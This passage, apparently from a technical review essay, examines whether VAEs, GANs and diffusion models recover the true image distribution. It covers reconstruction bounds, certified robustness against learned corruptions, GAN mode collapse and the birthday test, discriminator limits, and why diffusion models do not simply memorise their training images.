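‖G(x, δ) − x̃‖² ≤ E / (1 − α)

B is a number that depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero.

The published theorem gives the error bound as −(2R + m log 2π)/(1 − α), where R is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood and m is the number of pixel values. For a Gaussian decoder of variance 1, the log-likelihood is −½ times the squared error minus ½ m log 2π. The numerator, −(2R + m log 2π), is therefore the expected squared error, or an upper bound on it if R is not exact.

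The proof has two steps. The first shows that the ball around the encoder's mean that holds a share 1 − α of its probability contains at least one setting with an error of at most E/(1 − α). If every setting in the ball had a larger error, the ball alone would push the average above E, which is a contradiction. The second step limits how far that setting can be from the centre of the prior. Measured in the prior's units, the ball's radius is at most B · r, and the divergence limits the distance between the encoder's mean and the prior's centre to √(K₁ + … + Kₖ). The setting is therefore at most B · r + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) from the prior's centre.

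A smaller α tightens the error bound but increases one part of the radius r. The other part grows with the square root of the summed divergence bounds. Encoders that pass on more detail reconstruct better but usually have larger divergences. A larger radius includes more images, and the theorem does not limit how strange they may be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is close to zero on average but has a very tall, narrow spike. A decoder with such a spike in its error would do well on the VAE objective and still produce a terrible image at some setting within the radius.

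The theorem also guarantees very little for the paper's lighting model. That model has 256 latent dimensions and an average divergence of 65.8, so the second part of the radius is √131.6, or about 11.5. A ball with half the probability of a 256-dimensional Gaussian has a radius of about 16, so the theorem requires an ε of at least 27 to guarantee an error of at most 2E. Wong and Kolter used 17. That leaves at most 5.5 for r, and so little of the Gaussian lies within 5.5 of its centre that the theorem's upper bound on the error is more than 10⁶⁰ times E. They chose ε as the radius of the smallest ball that held the encoder's mean setting for every pair in a validation set. This rule is sensible, but the evidence for the resulting set has to come from measurements.

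Theorem 2, which covers sufficient likelihood, bounds the expected error over random settings within the radius r by E · H/(1 − α). H is a product of one factor per latent dimension, and each factor can grow exponentially with r and Kᵢ. With hundreds of dimensions, H is far too large for the bound to be useful unless the divergences are almost zero.

### What the measurements show

Wong and Kolter measured the reconstruction error of three models on test images, as the squared difference averaged over pixels. The first model learned to rotate, rescale and move handwritten digits. The second learned twelve software-generated corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs at the highest severity, including snow, frost and fog. The third learned from about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and was tested on 30 other scenes.

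| Condition | Reconstruction error | Approximation error | Expected error over random draws | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved and rotated digits | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 69.3 |
| Lighting | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 65.8 |

The reconstruction error uses the setting that the encoder computes from both images. The approximation error, which tests the necessary subset property, uses the best setting found by a search within the radius. The search starts at the encoder's mean and takes 50 gradient steps. The last error is measured by drawing settings at random and comparing the results with x̃.

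The approximation error is higher than the reconstruction error in every row, although it should be the lowest of the three because it should belong to the best setting available. The radius is not the reason on CIFAR-10, where it was 28 and the longest mean setting in the test set measured 26.6. The search is a more likely cause, because it starts from the exact mean, while the decoder was trained on means with added noise and may do worse without it. In the full CIFAR-10 results, the error is 0.005 before the search and 0.006 after it, so the search evidently found nothing better. The approximation errors are therefore upper limits on the true ones.

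The error over random draws is much larger because most random settings produce a different corruption from the one in x̃. If x̃ is a photograph of a dog with fog added, a random draw might produce a pixelated version of the same photograph, which differs from x̃ even if both are perfectly realistic. Wong and Kolter consider some of this error desirable, because a set with a low average error would contain little variety.

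This makes the last error a poor measure of faithfulness. A perfect generator would draw its outputs from the same distribution as x̃, and two independent draws from one distribution have an expected squared difference of twice its variance. A generator that did not use δ and always returned the blurry average of the twelve corrupted versions would have an expected error equal to the variance. That is half the perfect generator's error, even though the blurry average is not a realistic corruption.

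Low reconstruction error did not predict whether the images were good training data, either. Two generators had nearly the same approximation error (0.005 and 0.006), but only one produced better training data than the original images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on generated corruptions got 90.5% of corrupted test images right, against 87.7% for one trained on the original corrupted images. On three corruptions that neither had trained on, the scores were 89.6% and 85.0%. In the lighting test, networks had to label each pixel by its material, such as fabric or plastic. Training on generated lighting gave 41.5% accuracy, compared with 45.2% for training on the photographs of varied lighting and 37.2% for training with a single fixed light.

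### Scenes that the model has not seen

Theorem 1 applies to a pair whose reconstruction error and divergence are known, so if a developer knows them only for training pairs, the theorem covers only those pairs. A decoder could store every training scene, reconstruct each one perfectly, and still fail on new scenes. The theorem does not rule this out, because it includes neither the number of training images nor any assumption about where new scenes come from.

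The remedy is to measure both quantities on pairs from new scenes, as Wong and Kolter did. Even then, the average over 30 test scenes applies only to scenes of the same kind, and the check needs paired photographs, which are hard to get for weather. The number of conditions per scene may matter less. On the digits, a model trained on only one altered version of each image had an approximation error of 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 of a model trained with a new alteration each time an image was used.

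Statistical theory can partly substitute for measurement. A PAC-Bayes bound limits a model's average error on unseen data to its training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows as training moves the model away from a reference chosen in advance, and shrinks as the sample grows. Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, derived bounds of this type for a VAE's reconstruction error on test images. Because these bounds cover only reconstruction, a VAE with many holes in its latent space could still satisfy them.

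*Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) gives guarantees for both reconstruction and generation. For generation, it bounds the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions, which is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. Unlike total variation distance, the Wasserstein distance shrinks as generated images get closer to real ones, even if they never match exactly. But Chen and colleagues object that the proof treats the decoder as fixed and so ignores how well the decoder generalises, which is in doubt when a decoder may have memorised its training scenes.

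### Proving that a classifier withstands a learned condition

A learned perturbation set can also serve as a specification, an exact statement of what a classifier must do. For an image x with label y, the classifier must return y for every G(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Testing a thousand random values of δ can't establish this, because there are infinitely many others.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) developed a way to prove that the requirement holds. They join the generator and the classifier into a single network that takes δ as input and outputs a label. A verifier then replaces the curved functions in this network with straight-line bounds that contain them. If no setting of δ can cause an error within these looser bounds, the requirement holds for the real network too. If the verifier finds an apparent error, it checks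 whether the real network makes the same error. If the real network does not, the verifier tightens the bounds around that point and tries again.

They applied the method to 100 images per condition, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly when unaltered. The table shows how many images the verifier certified within 20 minutes at each radius.

| Condition | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
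|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (digits) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation (digits) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (digits) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Fog (CIFAR-10) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 99 | 94 |

An image may be uncertified because the verifier ran out of time, not because the classifier gets it wrong. The radii are also small. A random setting lies within 0.5 of the prior's centre 38% of the time with one latent dimension, 12% of the time with two, and less often with each further dimension. The rows are hard to compare because Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each condition, so the same radius can mean a strong change in one condition and a faint change in another.

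Training on generated images made certification easier. For sheared digits at a radius of 0.1, the verifier certified 62.4% of images for an ordinary classifier and 86.6% for one trained with Robey and colleagues' MDA. Wong and Kolter had earlier certified classifiers by adding random noise to δ and taking a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. On CIFAR-10, this method certified up to 39.4% of images at a radius of 3.9, which covers about half of the real corruptions. It certified none at a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of them.

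If the generator is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it covers images that don't match real conditions. If a fog generator never produces thick fog, a classifier that fails in thick fog can still be certified. A generator that produces impossible images as well as realistic ones can cause the opposite error, denying a certificate to a classifier that would do well on every real road. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and propose that people inspect the counterexamples to see whether the generator or the classifier is at fault. This helps only with impossible images, because a condition the generator never produces yields no counterexample to inspect.

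Even a good generator leaves a gap between the certified images and the real ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an average squared error of 0.005 per value puts the generated image a distance of √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9 from the real corrupted image it stands in for. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this distance is almost eight times 0.5, a usual limit for an attacker's changes in tests of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. A certificate for the generated image therefore doesn't extend to the real one unless the classifier also tolerates unusually large pixel changes.

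### Searching a GAN for a photograph

An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so reconstructing a photograph means searching for the random vector z whose output comes closest to it. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tried this with Progressive GAN, a 15-layer network, on images of churches and bedrooms. The search failed even on images that the GAN had generated, for which a perfect z must exist. A poor reconstruction of a real photograph could therefore result from a failure of the search.

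Bau and colleagues solved this by searching from the middle of the network. The early layers turn z into an intermediate array r, and the later layers turn r into an image. The later layers can make any image that the whole generator can make, so if no r reproduces an image, no z can. They trained a second network to guess z, computed the corresponding r, and searched for small adjustments to r that improved the match. This recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so when the method failed on a real photograph, the generator was the likely cause. However, the search also penalised large adjustments, so it did not try every r.

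The failures followed a pattern. When the GAN reconstructed photographs of churches, it drew clean scenes that left out large human figures and fences rather than distorting them. The bedroom GAN, given an image of a dining table with a white tablecloth, returned something like a bed with a white sheet. A street simulator with this fault could leave out pedestrians and still produce images of high average quality.

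Bau and colleagues note that a successful reconstruction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the early layers may be unable to produce the r that the search found. Even an exact match from a real z would show only that the generator can produce the image, since that z might lie in a region that random draws almost never reach.

For this reason they also counted how often objects appeared. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by type of object, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated bedrooms, and summarised the differences in one score. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6. StyleGAN, the best of three GANs, scored 22.6, Progressive GAN 85.2 and WGAN-GP 428.4. StyleGAN produced about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

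### When better reconstruction makes generation worse

Many current image generators are latent diffusion models, which combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model. The autoencoder learns to compress images into codes and restore them. The diffusion model then learns the distribution of these codes and generates new ones, which the decoder turns into images. Sinha and colleagues' D2C has this design. Like Bauer and Mnih's filter, the diffusion model replaces the standard Gaussian prior with one fitted to the codes the decoder was trained on.

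Every image from such a system comes out of the decoder, so the decoder limits the detail the system can render. The first versions of Stable Diffusion compressed a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers than the original. Small lettering on a distant sign may be lost in this compression, and improving the diffusion model cannot restore it. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* and warned that reconstruction could become a bottleneck in tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. For a learned simulator, reconstructing held-out photographs of the intended condition is therefore a useful first test. If snowflakes or lane markings disappear when the autoencoder encodes and decodes a real photograph, generated images are unlikely to have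 them.

Making the codes larger can improve reconstruction but make generation harder. In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) gave each cell of the code more numbers. Reconstruction improved, but the diffusion model had to be substantially larger and train for longer to generate images as good as before. A larger code keeps more detail, and the diffusion model has to learn how all of that detail varies together.

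The same trade-off appears within a single VAE. When Wong and Kolter moved their lighting model to its highest resolution, they multiplied the weight of the divergence term by ten so that its random samples would still look reasonable. The divergence fell from 146.6 to 106.1 and the reconstruction error rose from 0.0042 to 0.0055, though some of that rise may come from the higher resolution.

The arrangement of the codes matters as well as their size. Yao and colleagues trained their autoencoder to keep its codes similar to the features of a large pretrained vision network. This made the larger codes much easier for a diffusion model to learn, and their system reached a Fréchet Inception Distance of 1.35 on ImageNet.

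In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained vision network as the encoder, left it unchanged, and trained only a decoder to turn its features back into images. The features serve as the codes and are far larger than those of a typical VAE, yet with some changes to the diffusion model the distance fell to 1.13. Of the encoders they compared, MAE, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, gave the best reconstructions. DINOv2, which had learned to give similar features to different views of the same image, reconstructed less well, but diffusion models trained on its codes generated much better images than those trained on MAE's.

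## Can adversarial training recover the true distribution?

Adversarial training compares whole collections of images, whereas a reconstruction test takes real images one at a time. A single network, the discriminator, makes the comparison, so the result depends on which differences it can detect. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that G ends up equal to P, but they assumed a discriminator that could represent any function, which no real discriminator can.

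### The GAN objective

In a GAN, the discriminator D maximises and the generator minimises the same objective, the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula, in which P(x) and G(x) are the probability densities of the image x:

D(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + G(x))

Putting this formula into the objective gives 2·JS(P, G) − 2 log 2. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap. So against a perfect discriminator, the generator would minimise a proper measure of the difference between G and P.

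Even then, rare conditions would have little effect on the objective. The street generator described earlier shows snow in 0.5% of scenes instead of 2%. The perfect discriminator returns 0.02/0.025 = 0.8 on a snowy scene and slightly less than ½ on other scenes. This gives an objective of −1.381, compared with −1.386 for a perfect generator and 0 for a complete mismatch. Leaving out three quarters of the snow therefore raises the objective by about 0.005 out of a possible 1.386.

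Wasserstein GANs drop the logarithms from the original GAN objective, so the discriminator maximises the difference between its average output on real images and on generated ones. If the discriminator can be any function whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between images, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions.

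### What a discriminator of limited size can see

In practice the discriminator has a finite number of parameters, p, and trains on a finite number of images, m. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses the effects of these limits. By analogy with classifiers, it defines a GAN as generalising when the distance between a set of real images and a set of generated ones is close to the distance between the distributions P and G.

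Neither the Jensen–Shannon divergence nor the Wasserstein distance has this property. Suppose P is a Gaussian in many dimensions, scaled so that draws have length about 1. Two independent draws are then about 1.4 apart, so a fresh draw is far from every point in any sample of reasonable size. Arora and colleagues showed that the divergence between P and such a sample is log 2, its maximum, and that the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. A developer who compared samples using either measure would therefore give a poor score to a generator that reproduced P exactly and a perfect score to one that copied the training set.

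They proposed a weaker measure, the neural network distance, which considers only discriminators with p parameters and outputs between 0 and 1:

d(P, G) = the maximum, over these discriminators D, of | average of D over P − average of D over G |

This distance does generalise. With high probability, its value for two samples is within ε of its value for the two distributions if each sample has at least about

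m ≈ p · log(p/ε) / ε²

images, leaving out constants. The proof begins with one fixed discriminator. The probability that its average over m images is wrong by more than ε falls exponentially with mε². Networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so the number of discriminators that really differ grows exponentially with only about p · log(p/ε). Once mε² is well above that, it is unlikely that even one of them has a misleading average. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula.

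This result is useful for training because if the discriminators cannot distinguish a generator's output from the training images, they also cannot distinguish it from P. The guarantee holds even when training reuses the same images at every step. The result is also somewhat useful for generative augmentation. If the discriminators can compute a classifier's loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then the average loss on real data and the average loss on generated data differ by at most the neural network distance.

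The same theorem shows that a generator can win the game without covering P well. Let G consist of m images drawn at random from P, each with probability 1/m, where m is about p · log(p/ε)/ε². No discriminator with p parameters can distinguish this G from P by more than ε, so a generator that produces only m images can win. Giving the discriminator more training images does not change this, because the limit comes from p. The m images do not have to be in the training set, so a search for copied photographs might find none.

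This generator would be quite useful to a team that needs snow, because a million random street scenes include about 20,000 with snow and 2,000 with blizzards. The tolerance ε is a bigger problem. An otherwise perfect generator that leaves out snow has a total variation distance of 0.02 from P, so no discriminator's average output on its images can differ from the average on real ones by more than 0.02. To rule this generator out, ε has to be smaller than 0.02, and the formula then requires more than 1/0.02² = 2,500 images per parameter, even without the logarithm. With a million parameters, that is 2.5 billion images for snow and, using 0.002 instead, 250 billion for blizzards. The proof requires this many images. A real GAN may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

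### The birthday test

A small repertoire is a possible outcome of training, and the theorem leaves open whether real GANs end up with one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a way to check. Arora, Risteski and Zhang published a later version in 2018 as *Do GANs learn the distribution?*

The test relies on the birthday paradox, that among only 23 people it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. The tester draws a batch of s images from the generator, has a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and looks at these pairs for near-duplicates. Repeating this for several batches shows how often a batch contains one. If the generator produces N distinct images with equal probability, a batch has no duplicate with probability of about e^(−s²/2N). Setting this to ½ gives

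N = s² / (2 ln 2)

DCGAN, an early image GAN, was trained on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. A batch of about 400 of its images had a 50% chance of containing duplicates, which implies 400²/1.386, or about 115,000, distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. Arora and Zhang also found duplicates in 90% of batches of 640, which by the same reasoning implies about 89,000. They reported 160,000 because they squared the batch size of 400.

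The table gives their results for four GANs. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs in each of its ten classes, and they tested each class separately.

| Generator | Images | Batch size for a duplicate half the time | Implied number of distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 115,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 115,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 720,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 each | 180,000 each |
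| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 65,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 29,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats, lorries | 100 each | 7,200 each |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, frogs | 50 each | 1,800 each |

Stacked GAN had the best quality score of any model on CIFAR-10 at the time, yet it apparently made fewer distinct cars than the dataset contains. Its duplicates looked quite different from the closest training images, so they came from a lack of variety and not from copying. ALI, which trains an encoder along with the generator, did better on variety than DCGAN with a discriminator of about the same size.

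Arora and colleagues proved that a large enough mixture of generators can always match a discriminator of limited size, then proposed MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of several DCGANs. With five components, it raised the quality score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while one DCGAN five times as large reached only 7.34. On faces, however, a mixture of three produced duplicates as often as a single DCGAN did.

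The number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of DCGAN's discriminator, then levelled off. This would be expected if training exploited the discriminator's limits as the theorem allows, though Arora and Zhang called the experiment crude. Two other trials failed, one because faces from a VAE were too blurry to tell whether two were the same, and the other because about 5% of DCGAN's bedrooms had the same noise pattern, which displaced other candidate duplicates.

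The estimate also depends on what the viewer counts as a duplicate. The celebrity photographs show about 11,000 people, so even a batch of 400 real photographs should include seven or more pairs of the same person. The test measures variety fairly only if the viewer counts just nearly identical pictures as duplicates. The program and the viewer can also miss duplicates, which makes the estimate too high.

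Unequal probabilities have the opposite effect. Suppose a generator returns one particular image 10% of the time and never repeats any other. Half of all batches of 17 will contain that image at least twice, so the formula gives only about 200 distinct images. The test estimates 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, which equals the number of distinct images only when all are equally likely. DCGAN may therefore be able to produce many more than 115,000 faces if it produces some much more often than others.

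Arora and Zhang reasonably regarded such favouritism as a failure in its own right, but it is a much milder one. Their preprint also has a theorem that uses the rate of duplicates to put an upper bound on the number of images that make up nearly all of the output. The theorem can't hold in general. If one image has a probability of 2% and the rest never repeat, half of all batches of 84 contain a duplicate. The theorem would then put 99.5% of the output in a set of fewer than 6,000 images, but no finite set could contain that much of it.

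### Discriminators designed for their generators

A powerful discriminator can overfit the training sample, and a weak one can't detect missing variety. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) proposed a solution in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*. The discriminators only need to detect differences between P and the distributions that this kind of generator can produce, rather than every difference between any two distributions.

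Bai, Ma and Risteski therefore looked for discriminator classes that are small enough to generalise from a moderate sample, but whose distance is small only when the Wasserstein distance is also small, for every generator in the chosen class. They call this restricted approximability. With such a class, a generator whose samples measure as close to the training data must be close to P, and mode collapse would increase the measured distance. A limited discriminator can therefore enforce diversity in principle, but it is hard to find a suitable class for the generators that people use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, note that such results scale poorly with dimension or need strong assumptions, such as that the generator is invertible.

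### Smooth distributions

Another reply assumes that P is smooth, so that nearby images have similar probabilities. Liang (2017), in *How Well Can Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Densities*, and Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, studied how quickly the error can shrink as the number of training images n grows. For the best possible method on the hardest smooth P, the error is proportional to the larger of

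n^(−(α + β)/(2α + d)) and n^(−1/2)

Liang described a modified GAN that converges at a nearly optimal rate in high dimensions and in theory solves mode collapse. *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021) explains that an ordinary GAN can't benefit from the smoothness of the true distribution, because it compares its output with the training images themselves, which are a set of isolated points and so aren't smooth. Smoothing the sample before training on it solves this problem.

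For photographs, the rate is too slow to be useful if d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so with α = 2 and β = 1 the exponent is −3/3,076, and halving the error takes about 2^1025 times as many images. Real photographs probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) derives rates for that case. With 20 in place of 3,072 in the formula, halving the error would take 256 times as many images, but the right number for street scenes is unknown.

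Liang's later *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* (2018) adds that when β is less than d/2, estimating the distance between two distributions is as hard as learning one of them. In that case, a team with too few photographs to train a faithful generator would also have too few to measure how far its generator is from the true distribution, at least by that distance.

### Stopping before memorisation

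The bias potential model, which Yang and E used to show that stopping training early can bring G close to P, escapes the dependence on dimension altogether. With B for its fixed starting distribution, such as one that is uniform over all possible images, the model is

G(x) = B(x) · e^(−V(x)) / Z

V is a learned function and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises the average of V over the training images plus the logarithm of the average of e^(−V) over B. This makes V low at the training images without letting it become low everywhere. The main guarantee is for the version where V is a network with one hidden layer and only the output weights are trained. The loss is then convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution.

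As training goes on, one source of error shrinks and another grows. If the model could train on P directly, its divergence from P after time t would be at most c²/(2t), where c measures how far V has to move from its starting point. Training on a finite sample of n images disturbs the direction of training in proportion to 1/√n, and convexity limits the accumulated effect to roughly t/√n. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when t is proportional to n^(1/4), which gives an error bound proportional to n^(−1/4). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many images in any number of dimensions. If training continues much longer, the error from the finite sample becomes the larger of the two.

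The result requires P to have this form with a finite c, and c might be enormous for photographs. The bias potential model also has no discriminator. The result is evidence that early stopping can avoid both memorisation and the curse of dimensionality, but not that it does so in a GAN.

### Generators that fool every practical discriminator

These results leave open whether the largest discriminator anyone could hope to run would be enough for an arbitrary generator. Chen, Li and colleagues proved that it would not, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. They showed that a generator of constant depth and polynomial size can produce outputs that no network of polynomial size, depth and steepness can distinguish from P, even though its Wasserstein distance from P stays above a fixed constant. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of m, the length of the generator's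 random input. Even an unlimited supply of training images wouldn't help, because the theorem concerns averages over the full distributions.

The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that looks random. Suppose P is the distribution of 1,000 independent coin flips and the function turns 100 random bits into 1,000. It can output at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 possible strings, and nearly all the others differ from every one of its outputs in many places, so the Wasserstein distance is large. But a small circuit can compute the same function as any polynomial-size discriminator, so a discriminator that could distinguish the two distributions would break the pseudorandom generator.

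Chen, Li and colleagues extend the argument from coin flips to distributions more like images. They take a distribution P that another simple network can produce exactly from random numbers, then run that network on numbers whose digits are the pseudorandom bits. P has to be diverse, meaning that no distribution on 2^m or fewer points comes close to it.

They assume that there are constants c > 1 and k, and a family of functions from m bits to at least m^c bits (for all large enough m), with two properties. First, each output bit depends on only k input bits. Second, for every Boolean circuit of polynomial size, the difference between its average output on the function's results and on truly random bits is negligible, meaning smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in m, once m is large enough.

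The best-known candidate, by Oded Goldreich, computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to k randomly chosen input bits. Chen, Li and colleagues tried a rule that outputs whether the sum of three bits and the product of two others is odd or even. The discriminators they trained couldn't distinguish its output from random bits. D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal (2026), in *On the Common Bias of Majorities*, found polynomial-time attacks on a family of Goldreich's generators, but also discuss rules that resist all known attacks. The assumption requires only that one secure family exists.

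A proof without any assumption is unlikely to come soon. Chen, Li and colleagues showed that proving an explicit generator fools even a much weaker class of discriminators would settle long-standing questions about the power of circuits.

The events of October 2026 might seem to threaten the assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each, takes time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0, where n is the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. For any fixed number of variables per clause, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recount in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, they take time

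2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

These algorithms apply to the pseudorandom generators. Whether some seed of m bits produces a given output is a satisfiability problem with m variables and k variables per clause. For a truly random string the answer is almost always no, so solving the problem distinguishes the generator's output from random strings. But the time required still grows much faster than any polynomial, and the assumption concerns only circuits of polynomial size, so the algorithms don't contradict it. The refutation rules out a stronger assumption, that breaking some such generator takes time 2^(εm).

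The new algorithms have no practical effect on this question either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older algorithms on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

The theorem is a limited concern for training data, because a classifier is itself a network of polynomial size and can't be affected much by a difference that no such network can detect. If the generator also supplies the labels, every classifier of this kind has nearly the same average loss on generated data as on real data. The same holds within any condition that a network can recognise and that isn't vanishingly rare. Such a generator would show snow and blizzards in the right proportions even though it failed to recover P. The GANs in the birthday test had a much cruder fault, which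 people could see in a few hundred images.

### Mode coverage in recent GANs

Loss of variety remains a problem for GANs, although DCGAN and Stacked GAN are now of historical interest. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) tested R3GAN, a modern design, on two toy problems with points in a plane. In both, R3GAN mapped many random vectors to overlapping outputs. A score that only measures whether the generator can reach each real example may miss this fault.

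*CADMA* (2026) distinguishes two faults that are often both called mode collapse. In mode dropping, some clusters (modes) of the real data receive too few generated samples. In mode collapse, samples pile up in other clusters. Moving samples from six clusters into a seventh causes both faults, whereas replacing the samples of some clusters with unrealistic outliers causes only mode dropping. For example, a street simulator that generates extra sunny scenes in place of snowy ones has both faults, but if it generates noise in their place, it has only mode dropping.

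The most direct recent measurement comes from *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025), which measured what share of the operating patterns of eleven household appliances each GAN reproduced. One reproduced 3%, five reproduced between 12% and 26%, and WaveGAN reproduced 51%. Several of these GANs still scored well on the overall distribution of power, because a model that reproduces only one operating state can generate power at the right level.

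The paper's own method reached 61%. It sorts the recordings into similar operating states before adversarial training, so that no generator has to learn the whole mixture at once. A team simulating weather could likewise train separate generators on sunny, rainy and snowy scenes and decide how many of each to produce. This would preserve the conditions the team had thought to separate, but the snow generator could still leave out blizzards.

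## Why do diffusion models produce new images instead of copies?

A diffusion model is trained only to remove noise from noisy training images, without a discriminator. A model that learned the exact solution to this task would generate only copies of those images, so real diffusion models must produce new images because they don't learn it exactly.

### The exact denoiser

Dividing the formula for a noisy image, xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, by √aₜ gives a simpler version:

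y = x₀ + σ · ε, where σ = √((1 − aₜ) / aₜ)

For a given y, predicting the noise ε amounts to predicting the original image x₀, so the network is in effect a denoiser. Many training images could have led to the same y. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Training picks every image equally often, and Gaussian noise turns the image xᵢ into y with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). The best possible denoiser for the training set is therefore

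D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images with the values 0 and 1, and the input is y = 0.4. At σ = 1, the weights are proportional to exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92 for the image 0 and exp(−0.18) ≈ 0.84 for the image 1, so the average is about 0.48. At σ = 0.1, the weights are proportional to exp(−8) and exp(−18), so the image 0 has about 22,000 times the weight of the image 1, and the average is practically 0.

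Suppose these two values came from a real distribution in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best denoiser for that distribution would return about 0.49 at σ = 1 and 0.40 at σ = 0.1. So the exact denoiser for the sample is nearly right at high noise but badly wrong at low noise.

With thousands of pixels, the problem appears much earlier. If two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.3 in each of their 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance between them is about 276. Even at σ = 1, when the noise is as large as the whole range of brightness, the wrong image gets only about e^−138 times the weight of the right one, so D would return the original almost perfectly from an input that looks like pure noise to a person.

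*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why sampling with D ends at a training image. Each step moves the sample towards the training images in proportion to their weights. As the sample approaches one image, that image's weight rises and the pull towards it strengthens. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) adds that D would stop copying only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the dimension. Since real diffusion models produce new images with far less data, they must have learned something smoother than D.

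### Limited capacity

D depends on every training image, so a network can represent it only if it has enough parameters to store them all. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early hypothesis of this kind, that diffusion models generalise when the dataset is too large for a comparatively narrow network to memorise.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compares the training loss of a model that memorises with that of a model that generalises. A small network can store only part of a large dataset, so beyond some number of images the generalising model should have the lower loss. In the paper's experiments, this crossover predicted where trained networks switched from copying to producing new samples.

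Larger networks also need more data before they switch from memorising to generalising. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) compared two widths of U-Net, the usual type of network for denoising images, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. The wider networks still memorised at dataset sizes where the narrower ones had begun to generalise.

But limited capacity can't fully explain why diffusion models produce new images, because networks with ample capacity also produce them. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained a network with about 500 million parameters on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, or about ten parameters for each pixel value. When they stopped training early enough, none of the network's images were copies, and its Fréchet Inception Distance from the full CIFAR-10 collection was 5.4. With further training it began to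 copy, and networks trained on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10 eventually produced only copies.

### The time until copying begins

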